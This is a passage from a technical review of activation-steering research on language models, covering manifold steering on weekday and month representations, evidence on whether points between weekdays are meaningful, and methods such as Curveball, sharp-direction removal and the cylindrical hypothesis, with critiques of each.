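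**Pullback geometry** ($G_F$) measures a step by how much it changes the output. The matrix $J$ lists how strongly each output responds to each coordinate of the activation, and $g$ measures distances between outputs. A step in a direction that has no effect on the output has almost zero length, and the small term $\epsilon I$ keeps that length above zero.

These formulas are more an interpretation of the methods than the procedure that produced the paths. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the activation curve with a spline instead of estimating a density, and in the reverse test they matched outputs directly instead of calculating $J$.

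In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) calculated the pullback geometry for weekdays in the same family of models and trained a small network to approximate it. The network learns coordinates in which distances between activations match Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. It needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. The network's paths differed from those calculated directly by 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints, and each took about 30 seconds to compute instead of three minutes.

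The learned geometry kept outputs closer to natural ones than the better of linear and manifold steering did, by a factor of 12 on weekdays and 2.4 on months. On letters and ages it did worse than both. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their method replaced the whole activation while their versions of linear and manifold steering replaced only 64 principal components. All the paths ended at the target's centroid, but for weekdays the target became the most likely token at the end of only 29% of the linear and manifold paths, against 76% of theirs. Since the paths share an endpoint, this difference must come from how much of the activation each method replaced, not from the route. They have not yet tested a straight line through the full space, which is also the starting point of their own search.

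In this experiment, linear and manifold steering produced outputs almost equally far from natural ones on weekdays (0.1014 and 0.1011), and manifold steering was slightly worse on months and ages. This apparent failure to replicate the original result is weak evidence against it, because the interventions barely worked. The most likely token was a weekday at only 4–5% of the points on either weekday route.

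The original experiment had a similar imbalance, because linear steering replaced the whole activation while manifold steering replaced only the 64 components. This should make no difference for weekdays, because the activations of 49 prompts can differ from each other in at most 48 dimensions, and the components capture all of that variation. The same is true of the 48 letter prompts. The imbalance may still have mattered in the original results for months and ages. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 wordings of each weekday question, or 1,029 prompts, and 64 components can miss much of the variation among those.

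### Grids, confidence and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to two dimensions using the in-context grids of Park and colleagues. They used a 5-by-5 grid and prompts of 2,048 words, and fitted a smooth surface through the centroids, with each word's true position on the grid as its coordinates. Steering along one coordinate moved the model's predictions along the rows or columns with little change in the other direction, while linear steering again made them jump between the endpoints. The results were similar for a 9-by-9 cylinder.

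A larger model may also represent its confidence this way. In Llama 3.1 70B, weekday questions that added 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 or 16–20 days produced four separate circles, which together resembled a bent cylinder. Steering around a circle moved the output through the days in order, at least for the first three groups, but the outputs were more uncertain on the circles for larger numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that one could use this geometry to adjust a model's confidence. Testing this would require moving from circle to circle without changing the day.

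Their last example is a small recurrent network that predicts video frames of a car trying to escape from a valley. Steering the car's position along a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars between the two endpoints, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. The curve folds back so far that straight-line distances between activations had almost no correlation with distances along the output curve (0.06, against 0.99 for distances along the activation curve). But the researchers calculated the "outputs" on that output curve as probabilities, based on an activation's distance to average activations at known positions, so the two curves are bound to agree. The video frames are better evidence.

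### Changing a believed mean without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* applies the same idea to a quantity whose intermediate values clearly make sense. In the experiment, Llama-3.2-1B read long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its probabilities for the next number show what distribution it expects. After about 100 numbers, these probabilities closely matched the true distribution. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed the same, the activations followed a curve.

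The steering experiment moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, aiming to change only the model's belief about the mean. Steering along a straight line also changed its belief about the variance, which was much larger by the time the expected mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the centroids raised the mean while the spread stayed close to 100.

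The curve in activation space doesn't fully explain this. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation and applies a linear readout, so going halfway roughly averages the scores for each number. If the scores followed exact normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average would be

$$\tfrac12\left[-\frac{(x-300)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{(x-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

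which describes a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread. The extra variance must therefore come from the normalisation or from outputs that are not quite normal. For example, if the model gives very unlikely numbers more probability than a normal distribution would, averaging the scores leaves too much probability near 300 and 700. An even mixture of the two original distributions would have a standard deviation of 224.

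A broad output can occur naturally. When the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's expected mean adjusted quickly, but the spread of its output widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Linear steering may produce something like this uncertainty, which is still the wrong result if the goal is a confident belief in a mean of 500.

Linear probes gave similar results. Steering straight from the probe for a mean of 300 to the probe for 700 distorted the outputs, while steering along a path interpolated through the probes for intermediate means preserved the spread, but only between about 300 and 500. Adding the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread did not predict the activations when both changed, so controlling both would require fitting a surface instead of separate curves.

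### When the route matters

Linear and manifold steering start and end at the same points, so there is little reason to prefer either for a complete change from Monday to Thursday. A researcher who wants Wednesday can go directly to Wednesday's centroid. The curve is useful for values that have no centroid. Such values are hard to interpret for weekdays but ordinary for an estimated mean. A good test would be to fit the curve to every other age and check whether it passes near the centroids of the ages left out, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their helix on numbers left out of the fit.

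Manifold steering also uses more information than linear steering, because its curve passes through the centroids of all the values in between. A fairer comparison would be steering in straight steps from each centroid to the next. If the weekday centroids were evenly spaced on a circle, this path would stay within a tenth of the radius of the circle. If it worked as well as manifold steering, the gain over linear steering would come from passing through the intermediate centroids rather than from the smooth curve between them. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations through temperatures in steps of this kind, and the model's word choices changed smoothly.

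Fitting the curve requires a label for every prompt and, for letters, ages and grids, the correct order or layout. The order of weekdays and months can be read from the angles of their centroids, but only because the centroids already form a clear ring. Oozeer and colleagues' learned geometry removes some of these requirements, but it worked least well on the tasks with many answers.

In the four question tasks, the model's answer is a value of the steered variable, and the intervention takes place just before the model answers. The activations at that point may be curved largely because the model is about to turn them into its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not steered intermediate variables, which a model uses to work out something else. In early layers, *Spokes, not a Ring* found that moving around the weekday ring changed the output in steps rather than smoothly.

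## Whether the points between weekdays mean anything to the model

Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday passes through many points that don't correspond to any day. Only the seven centroids come from the model's activations, and interpolation supplies the rest of the curve. Giving the points in between a meaning assumes that ordinary inputs sometimes produce such activations and that later layers treat them as intermediate values. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim call this the continuous manifold assumption and test it on the weekday ring.

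The ring's shape doesn't show whether the points between weekdays mean anything to the model. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months from how often month names occur near each other, and their derivation needs only twelve separate words, with nothing between them.

### Evidence for a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues' first plots showed nothing between neighbouring days, so they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected Mistral 7B's layer 30 activations onto the plane of the weekdays. The early versions lay towards the previous day and the late versions towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. This is the most direct evidence for continuity, because the activations came from text rather than from an edit. But they did not test whether the model uses these shifts.

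Their sweep of 100 angles around the circle included many points between days, but it doesn't show whether those points mean anything to the model. They recorded only the model's highest-scoring answer at each angle, which has to switch abruptly somewhere even if the scores change gradually.

The smooth steering results look stronger. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations around the ring at layer 28, probability passed steadily from each day to the next. Bhalla and colleagues found similar behaviour at layer 19 for temperature, colour, age and weekdays. For temperature, they divided the scale into 5–10 equal ranges and averaged the activations in each. They then moved in a straight line between successive averages in 5–10 steps, adding the displacement to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the scale. After the words ", which is", the probabilities of "freezing", "chilly",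 "warm", "burning" and similar words changed smoothly. For colour, they used hex codes (six-character codes for colours on web pages) and tracked colour names from red to purple.

Temperature and colour clearly have values between the averages. A prompt can give a temperature of 71 degrees as easily as 70 or 72, so natural activations probably lie near the path. No prompt obviously corresponds to a point between Wednesday and Thursday.

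Smooth outputs can also come from inputs that make no sense. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, replaced a word's embedding with a blend of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". Llama 3's answer to whether the fruit was red moved smoothly between "yes" and "no" as the blend changed. Asked for the fruit's most common colour, the model answered "green" near the middle, rather than red or yellow. Marro and colleagues interpret this as knowledge of a fruit between the two. A simpler explanation is that both fruits can be green, so both embeddings support that answer. No text contains such a word, so the smooth change can't show that the points in between occur naturally.

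### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered much earlier, at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. They edited the weekday token in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train":

$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

Here $a$ is the token's activation, $c_s$ is the centroid of the day in the sentence, and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the fitted ring. The edit changes the day but leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The experiment uses ordinary sentences because a question about weekdays might itself force the output to jump from day to day. In Wurgaft and colleagues' questions, the seven days together had 74% of the next-token probability, compared with 2% at the end of these sentences.

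As the activation moved around the ring at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. The output changed more smoothly with steering at layer 28.

They also measured sensitivity at individual points with the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each coordinate of the layer-28 activation responds to each coordinate of the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines the sensitivity to small changes in all directions. They calculated this norm at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from the centre. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and each low region extended radially, like a spoke.

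Low sensitivity matters because natural activations often lie in the stable regions described earlier. If the points between days were just as natural, one would expect low sensitivity there too. The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at them:

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
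| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong only for pushes along the ring. In Llama, combined sensitivity was just 12% higher between days, and in GPT-2 XL it was nearly the same everywhere. This is good evidence that Llama and Mistral separate the days, but weaker evidence that the points between them are unnatural.

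The change from one day to the next is also more gradual than the word "step" suggests. If sensitivity along the ring varied like a sine wave, a ratio of 3.71 would put about 68% of the change in the middle half of the gap between two days, compared with 50% for a perfectly steady change.

Another possible explanation is that the seven minima come from the seven weekday names among the model's output tokens. Steering around the ring strongly changes the scores of those tokens, even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 weekday tokens from the output, each name with and without a leading space, and recalculated the probabilities. The overall change became much smaller, but the seven peaks between days remained. The tokens whose scores most regularly rose and fell seven times per turn were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no closer to the weekdays'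 vectors than those of random tokens. The weekday names therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

### Why early and late layers disagree

Different prompts cannot explain the disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues, because the same pattern appeared on their questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one.

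The number of remaining layers probably explains much of the difference, since a smooth path at layer 28 has few layers left in which to turn into steps. Shinkle and Heimersheim interpolated between pairs of prompts in GPT-2 Large and varied both the layer they edited and the layer they measured. When there were more layers between the two, the plateaus were flatter and the jump was sharper. Suppose each layer moves a point towards the nearer of two days, so that a position $t$ between them, from 0 to 1, becomes $3t^2 - 2t^3$. A point a quarter of the way along would move to 0.16 after one layer, 0.07 after two and 0.01 after three, while the midpoint would not move.

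In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come mostly from the MLPs. When Shinkle and Heimersheim fixed the MLPs' outputs at their averages over the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, but doing the same to attention had little effect. Saturated attention scores therefore don't seem to be the main cause of plateaus in that model.

Whether steps appear also depends on the values, not just the layer. Marro and colleagues edited the input embeddings, before any layer had run, and still saw smooth changes between apples and bananas. Some of Shinkle and Heimersheim's prompt pairs also gave nearly straight lines.

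The comparison on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions also changes both the layer and the variable being steered. The weekday token carries the day named in the question, and the answer position carries the answer. Steering the answer position early would not have been informative because the answer isn't there yet; edits to that position had no success before layer 18. The smooth and stepped results therefore concern different variables, and both can be correct.

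A smooth response to steering just before the output is weak evidence that the model has a continuous weekday variable, because the remaining layers pass changes almost directly to the token scores. But abrupt jumps between days after steering at layer 2 don't prove that the layer stores seven separate states. The contrast between days and the points between them grew from layer to layer, so later layers may be sorting a continuous input into days. Even then, the points between days would not act as intermediate values in the computation that follows.

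### Clock time lies almost at right angles to the ring

If position on the ring represented continuous time, a point between two days would most naturally represent an hour. Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama with sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Nearly all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane, and the main direction for clock time was at 88 degrees to that plane.

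They did reproduce the effect Engels and colleagues found in Mistral. Early times moved the activation slightly towards the previous day, and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. On an evenly spaced ring, where a day spans 51.4 degrees, that shift would equal about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

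To find out whether the model uses the shift, the researchers edited the weekday token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the expected hour from the probabilities the model gave to 625 ways of writing a time, including "7pm" and "19:00". They chose 12 of 32 sentence openings, leaving out those where the model already strongly favoured one hour, because an edit could hardly have changed its prediction.

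| Edit to the weekday token | Change in predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Up to halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day | Under 0.02 hours |
| Same-sized push in a random direction | Under 0.03 hours |
| Same-sized push off the ring, towards "early" | −1.8 hours |
| Same-sized push off the ring, towards "late" | +1.1 hours |

If the points between weekdays represented times of day, moving halfway to the next day should change the time by 12 hours. It changed by about a minute, even though the edit was several times larger than any shift that a clock time caused. This is the clearest result against the time-of-day interpretation, because the off-ring pushes show that the same token carries information about the hour.

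### Uncertainty moves activations inwards

A point between Monday and Tuesday could instead represent the model's uncertainty about which day is right. This would fit the outputs under late steering, which split probability between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves". The sentences ranged from certainty about one day, through an even balance, to certainty about the other. They read the layer 28 activations at the final full stop.

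The activations stayed near the two candidate days' spokes instead of filling the arc between them. As the sentence became more balanced, they moved towards the centre. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius to 0.43, while the distance from the nearest spoke hardly changed (0.19 and 0.22 of the gap between neighbouring days). When a sentence favoured the other day, 76–95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Averaging the two groups would have given a misleading point between the days, so Gupta and colleagues analysed them separately.

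Five other sets of sentences, which expressed uncertainty with percentages, odds or different adverbs, gave the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. This is the most important case, because only the arc between neighbours is free to represent uncertainty. The arc from Monday to Wednesday, for example, runs through Tuesday, so its midpoint could hardly mean "Monday or Wednesday".

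The model may also represent its uncertainty more clearly somewhere other than the full stop. In web text, the ring shrank to roughly a tenth of its size at the tokens after the weekday, and the day was hardly readable there, though the sentences about flights evidently preserved more of the ring.

### Web text forms seven clusters

Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday, to search for meanings that nobody had thought to test. Activations for the same day scatter widely in such text.

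Most of this scatter came from the preceding text. Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter within each day fell from 0.65 of the ring's radius to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly moved or rescaled all seven days together.

The subtraction doesn't guarantee this result. It removes a shift that all seven days share, but it would not have removed a rotation of the days around the ring, and there was little sign that the context had caused one.

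Every excerpt ended in one of seven weekday tokens, and Gupta and colleagues read the activation at that token, where the identity of the word is clearest, so seven clusters are unsurprising. The experiment would not have included phrases such as "the night before the meeting", which might place an activation between days without naming one.

### Testing a variable with real intermediate values

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be unusually likely to show separate states because there are only seven. They suggest colour as a better test of other manifolds. With a continuous variable, researchers could fit the curve to some values and compare the points in between with activations from prompts that contain the values left out.

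This would also address their concern that sensitivity might be high between weekdays because the spline misses the places where intermediate activations would lie. Measuring at several distances from the centre makes this explanation less likely, but intermediate activations could still lie outside the measured area. Real activations for the missing values would show where the curve should go.

The release dates that Modell used would suit such a test, since they run from 1950 to 2020 and are given as decimal years. Layer 2 would be too early to intervene, because linear readouts of these dates in Llama 2 7B improved through the first half of the layers. A researcher could instead steer at a middle layer and measure the effect at several later ones. Moving the activation to 1983.5 should then have the same effect as naming a work from the middle of 1983, including on questions whose answer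 isn't a year.

Uneven steps wouldn't by themselves show that the variable is discrete, because they could come from how people write its values. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) compared representations of neighbouring numbers in six models. The gap between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the typical gap, and the effect was much larger at 100, but there was no such jump around 15. The number of tokens doesn't fully explain the effect, because the Llama models store both "9" and "10" as single tokens. Temperatures showed no comparable jump at the boundary between cold and hot, which makes temperature a promising variable if the test accounts for changes in the number of digits.

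Such a jump may also matter in some layers and not others. In Llama, Cacioli pushed activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. When the model had to pick the larger of two numbers, this changed its confidence by 0.62 logits at layer 5 but by only 0.02 at layer 16, even though the boundary was clearly visible there.

A continuous variable could also show how far to trust the sensitivity measure. Gupta and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand what causes plateaus, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. A researcher could fit the curve only to 70 and 72 degrees, then measure sensitivity at activations from real prompts about 71 degrees. If sensitivity were as high there as it is between weekdays, high sensitivity between Monday and Tuesday would no longer be evidence that the model represents nothing between the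 two days.

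## Steering broad traits whose geometry is unknown

Manifold steering needs labels that place each activation along a curve. For traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or rudeness, researchers usually have only pairs of responses, one with the trait and one without. The mean activations of the two sets determine only a straight line. Researchers therefore steer most traits with difference-of-means vectors, which often work on average but fail on many inputs. These failures may occur because the activations lie along a curve, because later layers respond disproportionately to a small part of the vector, or because different inputs need different vectors.

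### How well straight lines work on average

Persona vectors are a good example of what linear steering can do. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure takes a written description of a trait and builds a difference-of-means vector from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Later work extracted a vector for each end of five standard personality dimensions and combined these vectors. Anthropic reports that one direction, the "Assistant Axis", tracks assistant-like behaviour in several open-weight models.

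Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether the effects of such vectors are predictable. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and measured how often it gave the answer that fits a persona, such as a narcissist. They varied the strength $m$ of the steering vector and the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, from 0 to 128. Their model of the probability $p$ of the persona's answer is

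$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Each unit of steering therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. On strengths left out of the fit, predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities across five personas. The correlation was also 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

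A constant effect on the log-odds can produce uneven changes in probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to 7%. Uneven changes in behaviour alone therefore don't show that steering is nonlinear.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages over 100 prompts, which can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose steering adds 3 to the log-odds for three quarters of the prompts and subtracts 1 for the rest, all starting at 50%. The average probability rises to 78%, even though a quarter of the prompts moved the wrong way. The formula also fails when steering is strong. Beyond a strength of about 3 for some personas and 1.5 for others, the effect stops growing steadily, and very strong steering brings the answers back towards 50%. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and Bigelow and colleagues used the best one.

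### When steering vectors are unreliable

Steering has a much worse record on individual inputs. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* looked for signs of unreliable steering in the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. This suggests reliability depends more on the behaviour,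 or its dataset, than on the exact vector.

The thesis presents these results as support for its hypothesis that a fixed vector is too simple. A curved code would make the paired differences disagree, as the one-day steps around the weekday ring do, but so would noise or a dataset that mixes several behaviours. Separability may also be a less reliable warning sign than these results suggest. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which separability did not consistently predict steering success.

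### Steering through a polynomial space

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, assume that the activations do curve. Their method takes a straight step in a space that also contains products of the activation's coordinates. It uses the polynomial kernel

$$k(x,y) = (x\cdot y + \gamma)^p$$

usually with $p$ equal to 2 or 3. For activations with two coordinates, $p = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the kernel equals the dot product of two longer lists of the form

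$$\big(x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ 1\big)$$

This helps with the two concentric circles from earlier, whose centroids coincide. The first two entries each average 0.5 on the radius-1 circle and 2 on the radius-2 circle, so the difference of means is no longer zero.

The method has four steps:

1. Apply PCA in the polynomial space to the training activations and keep 20 components. Call the map from an activation to these components $\phi$.
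2. Average the components for each class, subtract, and scale the difference to length 1. Call the result $\hat z$.
3. For each generated token, move $\phi(h)$ by $\alpha\hat z$ and map the result back to an activation.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the 20 components missed.

The steered activation is therefore

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h) + \alpha \hat z\big) + h - \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h)\big)$$

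The inverse $\phi^{-1}$ can only be approximate. On the inner circle, the point (1, 0) has squared coordinates of 1 and 0. Adding the difference between the class means changes these squares to 2.5 and 1.5, but leaves the entries for $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged. No activation has this combination, so the method has to estimate a suitable activation from the training activations.

### Measuring whether a trait is curved

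To show that activations are curved, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code $z$ and then reconstruct it. They compared two distances between codes:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{geo}}(z_1,z_2)}{\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert}$$

The ratio's numerator is the length of the shortest path between two codes, measured by how far the reconstructed activation moves along that path. The denominator is the straight-line distance between the codes. Across 500 random pairs for each of four behaviours, many ratios were far from 1, which the paper presents as evidence against a flat geometry.

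The two distances in $R$ use different units. If the autoencoder reconstructed each activation by multiplying its code by 3, $R$ would be 3 even in a flat space. A fairer measure would divide the path's length by the straight-line distance between the same two activations. That ratio is about 1.4 from Monday to Thursday on the weekday ring.

*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a more informative measure, though on image-generation models. It fits a path through activations for five degrees of an attribute and calculates the share of the path's variation that a straight line leaves unexplained. This share was 25% for curly hair and 14% for facial expression. For comparison, it would be 4% for a point moving steadily around a quarter circle and 17% for a semicircle. The curved path also followed the average activations for the five degrees better than a straight direction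 did. A similar test for language models would need responses with intermediate degrees of sycophancy or rudeness.

The Curveball datasets don't provide intermediate responses. A language model wrote most of the examples to be as different as possible. For the four tones, neutral responses had to score 5–20 out of 100 and the others 90–100. Without intermediate responses, there is no way to check whether the path between the two groups passes through natural activations.

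### How much Curveball gains

Raval and colleagues tested four behaviours with multiple-choice questions and four tones with open-ended responses, using roughly 5,700 to 9,800 training examples for each. The behaviours included corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The table shows the increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points, or in a language model's rating of the tone out of 100:

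| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigibility | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
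| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |

Curveball outperformed linear steering on seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons but only three of the eight tone comparisons. In Phi, linear steering changed tone by 61–90 points but multiple-choice answers by less than 3, so it may have been badly tuned for those questions.

Curveball also had more settings to tune. Raval and colleagues searched over kernels, degrees and other constants for the best reconstruction of the activations. The search included degree 1, which makes the method linear while keeping the 20 components. That version would be the obvious control, but they report no steering results for it.

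Curveball may also do better because it adjusts the size of the push to each activation. In Llama, it beat linear steering on self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking, and for these behaviours it tended to push activations further when they were further from their matched targets (correlations of 0.38–0.54). For corrigibility, where it did worse than linear steering, the correlation was −0.42. Linear steering with a separate strength for each input might capture some of this gain.

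In an experiment that directly varied the curvature of artificial spheres, Curveball's advantage over the linear method grew with curvature. But the more curved spheres were also smaller. Relative to the sphere's radius, the same linear push was 200 times as large at the highest curvature as at the lowest, so the linear method may have failed partly because it overshot.

### Sharp directions in the steering vector

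Azizi and colleagues study a different kind of curvature, in the model's response rather than in the set of activations. They choose a target token $y$ that often begins a response with the desired behaviour, such as "Actually" for correcting a user's misconception. The loss is the average of $-\log p(y)$ over inputs $x$ when they steer with $v$, and the steering Hessian is its matrix of second derivatives:

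$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p(y \mid x, v)\big], \qquad H = \nabla_v^2 L(v)$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top H u$ measures how strongly the loss curves as $v$ moves along $u$. Directions with the most curvature are called sharp, and those with almost none are called flat. Computing the full matrix is impractical with 4,096 dimensions, but researchers can estimate its product with any direction from the loss gradients at two nearby vectors. Forty rounds of this on 12 prompts were enough to approximate the sharpest directions.

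The remedy is to subtract the part of the steering vector that lies in the 15 sharpest directions. If $P$ is the projection onto them, the cleaned vector is

$$v_{\text{clean}} = v - Pv$$

This part usually makes up 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes the vector's direction (the cosine similarity with the original is at least about 0.974).

Azizi and colleagues argue that later layers amplify sharp directions in ways that vary from input to input. But a direction can be sharp simply because it controls the answer well. Suppose there are two possible answers and the log-odds of the target are $w\cdot v$, as in a simple linear model. The Hessian is then

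$$H = p(1-p)\,w w^\top$$

and the only sharp direction is $w$, which is also the best direction for steering. Whether sharp directions do harm is therefore a question for experiments.

### Whether sharp directions reverse behaviour

Azizi and colleagues tested four behaviours at three layers each in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They rescaled the sharp part to the full vector's length, which made it 4 to 10 times longer than it is within that vector. When they steered with only this rescaled part, 53–100% of cases counted as reversed.

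A case counted as reversed if the steered model gave the target token a lower probability than an opposing token. The reversal rate doesn't account for which token was more likely before steering, so it also includes cases where steering helped slightly but not enough. Random directions had reversal rates of 60–86% in most conditions, and only 17 of the 36 rates for sharp directions were above that range. The clearest examples are in Llama, where the rate for sycophancy was 99–100% at all three layers.

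The results for the cleaned vector are more convincing. In open-ended text, it did better than the ordinary vector in all 25 conditions. For positive tone in Mistral, for example, the score at one layer rose from 0.67 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. For sycophancy, the ordinary vector had made the models less honest, and cleaning it reduced this effect by 0.01 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 200 prompts per condition.

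Weaker steering might also have reduced the damage. The main comparison used one strength for each behaviour. In Llama, text steered with the cleaned vector stayed three to four times closer to unsteered text, by a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. Testing the ordinary vector at its best strength would show how much of the gain comes from removing the sharp part.

Azizi and colleagues found evidence against some simpler explanations. Cleaning the ordinary vector worked better than reversing its sign in 8 of 10 sycophancy conditions. In one test on tone, removing the directions in which activations vary most made steering worse, so it matters which prominent directions are removed. But they built each steering vector from only 20 pairs of examples, and more pairs might have averaged out some of the harmful part.

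### Overlapping concepts and the cylindrical hypothesis

Gao and colleagues keep the assumption that concepts are straight directions but allow them to overlap. For one input, let $v_d$ be the change from the original activation to one that expresses the target concept in fluent text. They write it as a sum of contributions from concept directions $a_i$:

$$v_d = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i$$

The line along $v_d$ is the axis of a cylinder. The contributions sum to a vector along this axis, so their perpendicular components cancel out. A steering vector estimated from other inputs will usually point slightly away from the axis. According to the cylindrical representation hypothesis, whether this error helps or hurts depends on its direction around the axis.

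Suppose the target concept is (0.8, 0.6), another concept is (0.8, −0.6), and the ideal change is their sum, (1.6, 0). The steering vectors (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) are both 11 degrees from the ideal direction, but they mix the concepts differently. The first is about 0.79 times the target plus 0.46 times the other concept, and the second swaps those weights. In a space with more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can also produce the same $v_d$, so researchers can't tell from $v_d$ alone which errors will help.

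Overlap alone doesn't explain why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others. If the readout were also linear, adding the vector would change every input's log-odds by the same amount, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, and inputs would differ only in their starting log-odds. Any other difference, such as steering that shifts some inputs in the wrong direction, requires a nonlinear response in later layers.

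Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts from text, code and mathematics, in Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B. They gradually removed the part of each steering vector perpendicular to an input's own $v_d$. The target concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. This supports a trade-off between the two parts of the vector. Removing the perpendicular part isn't yet a practical remedy, because calculating $v_d$ requires an activation from a version of the prompt that already asks for the concept.

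Their other tests are weaker. Inputs with similar $v_d$ did not need similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.034), as the hypothesis predicts, but noise or a curved code could give the same result. They also fitted the effect of steering to

$$\sin^m\theta\,\cos^n\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the steering vector and $v_d$, and $m$ and $n$ are positive. The best fit had a single clear peak, as expected. But the formula gives zero when $\theta$ is zero, so it predicts that a perfectly aligned vector has no effect, which contradicts the claim that the axis is the ideal direction.

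### Learning the map instead of choosing it

Curveball fixes the kind of curve in advance. Kim (2026), in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models*, gives a more general formulation. Like an alignment map, an invertible function $f$ turns the activation into new coordinates. Kim adds to some of them and maps the result back:

$$h' = f^{-1}\Big(f(h) + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i\Big)$$

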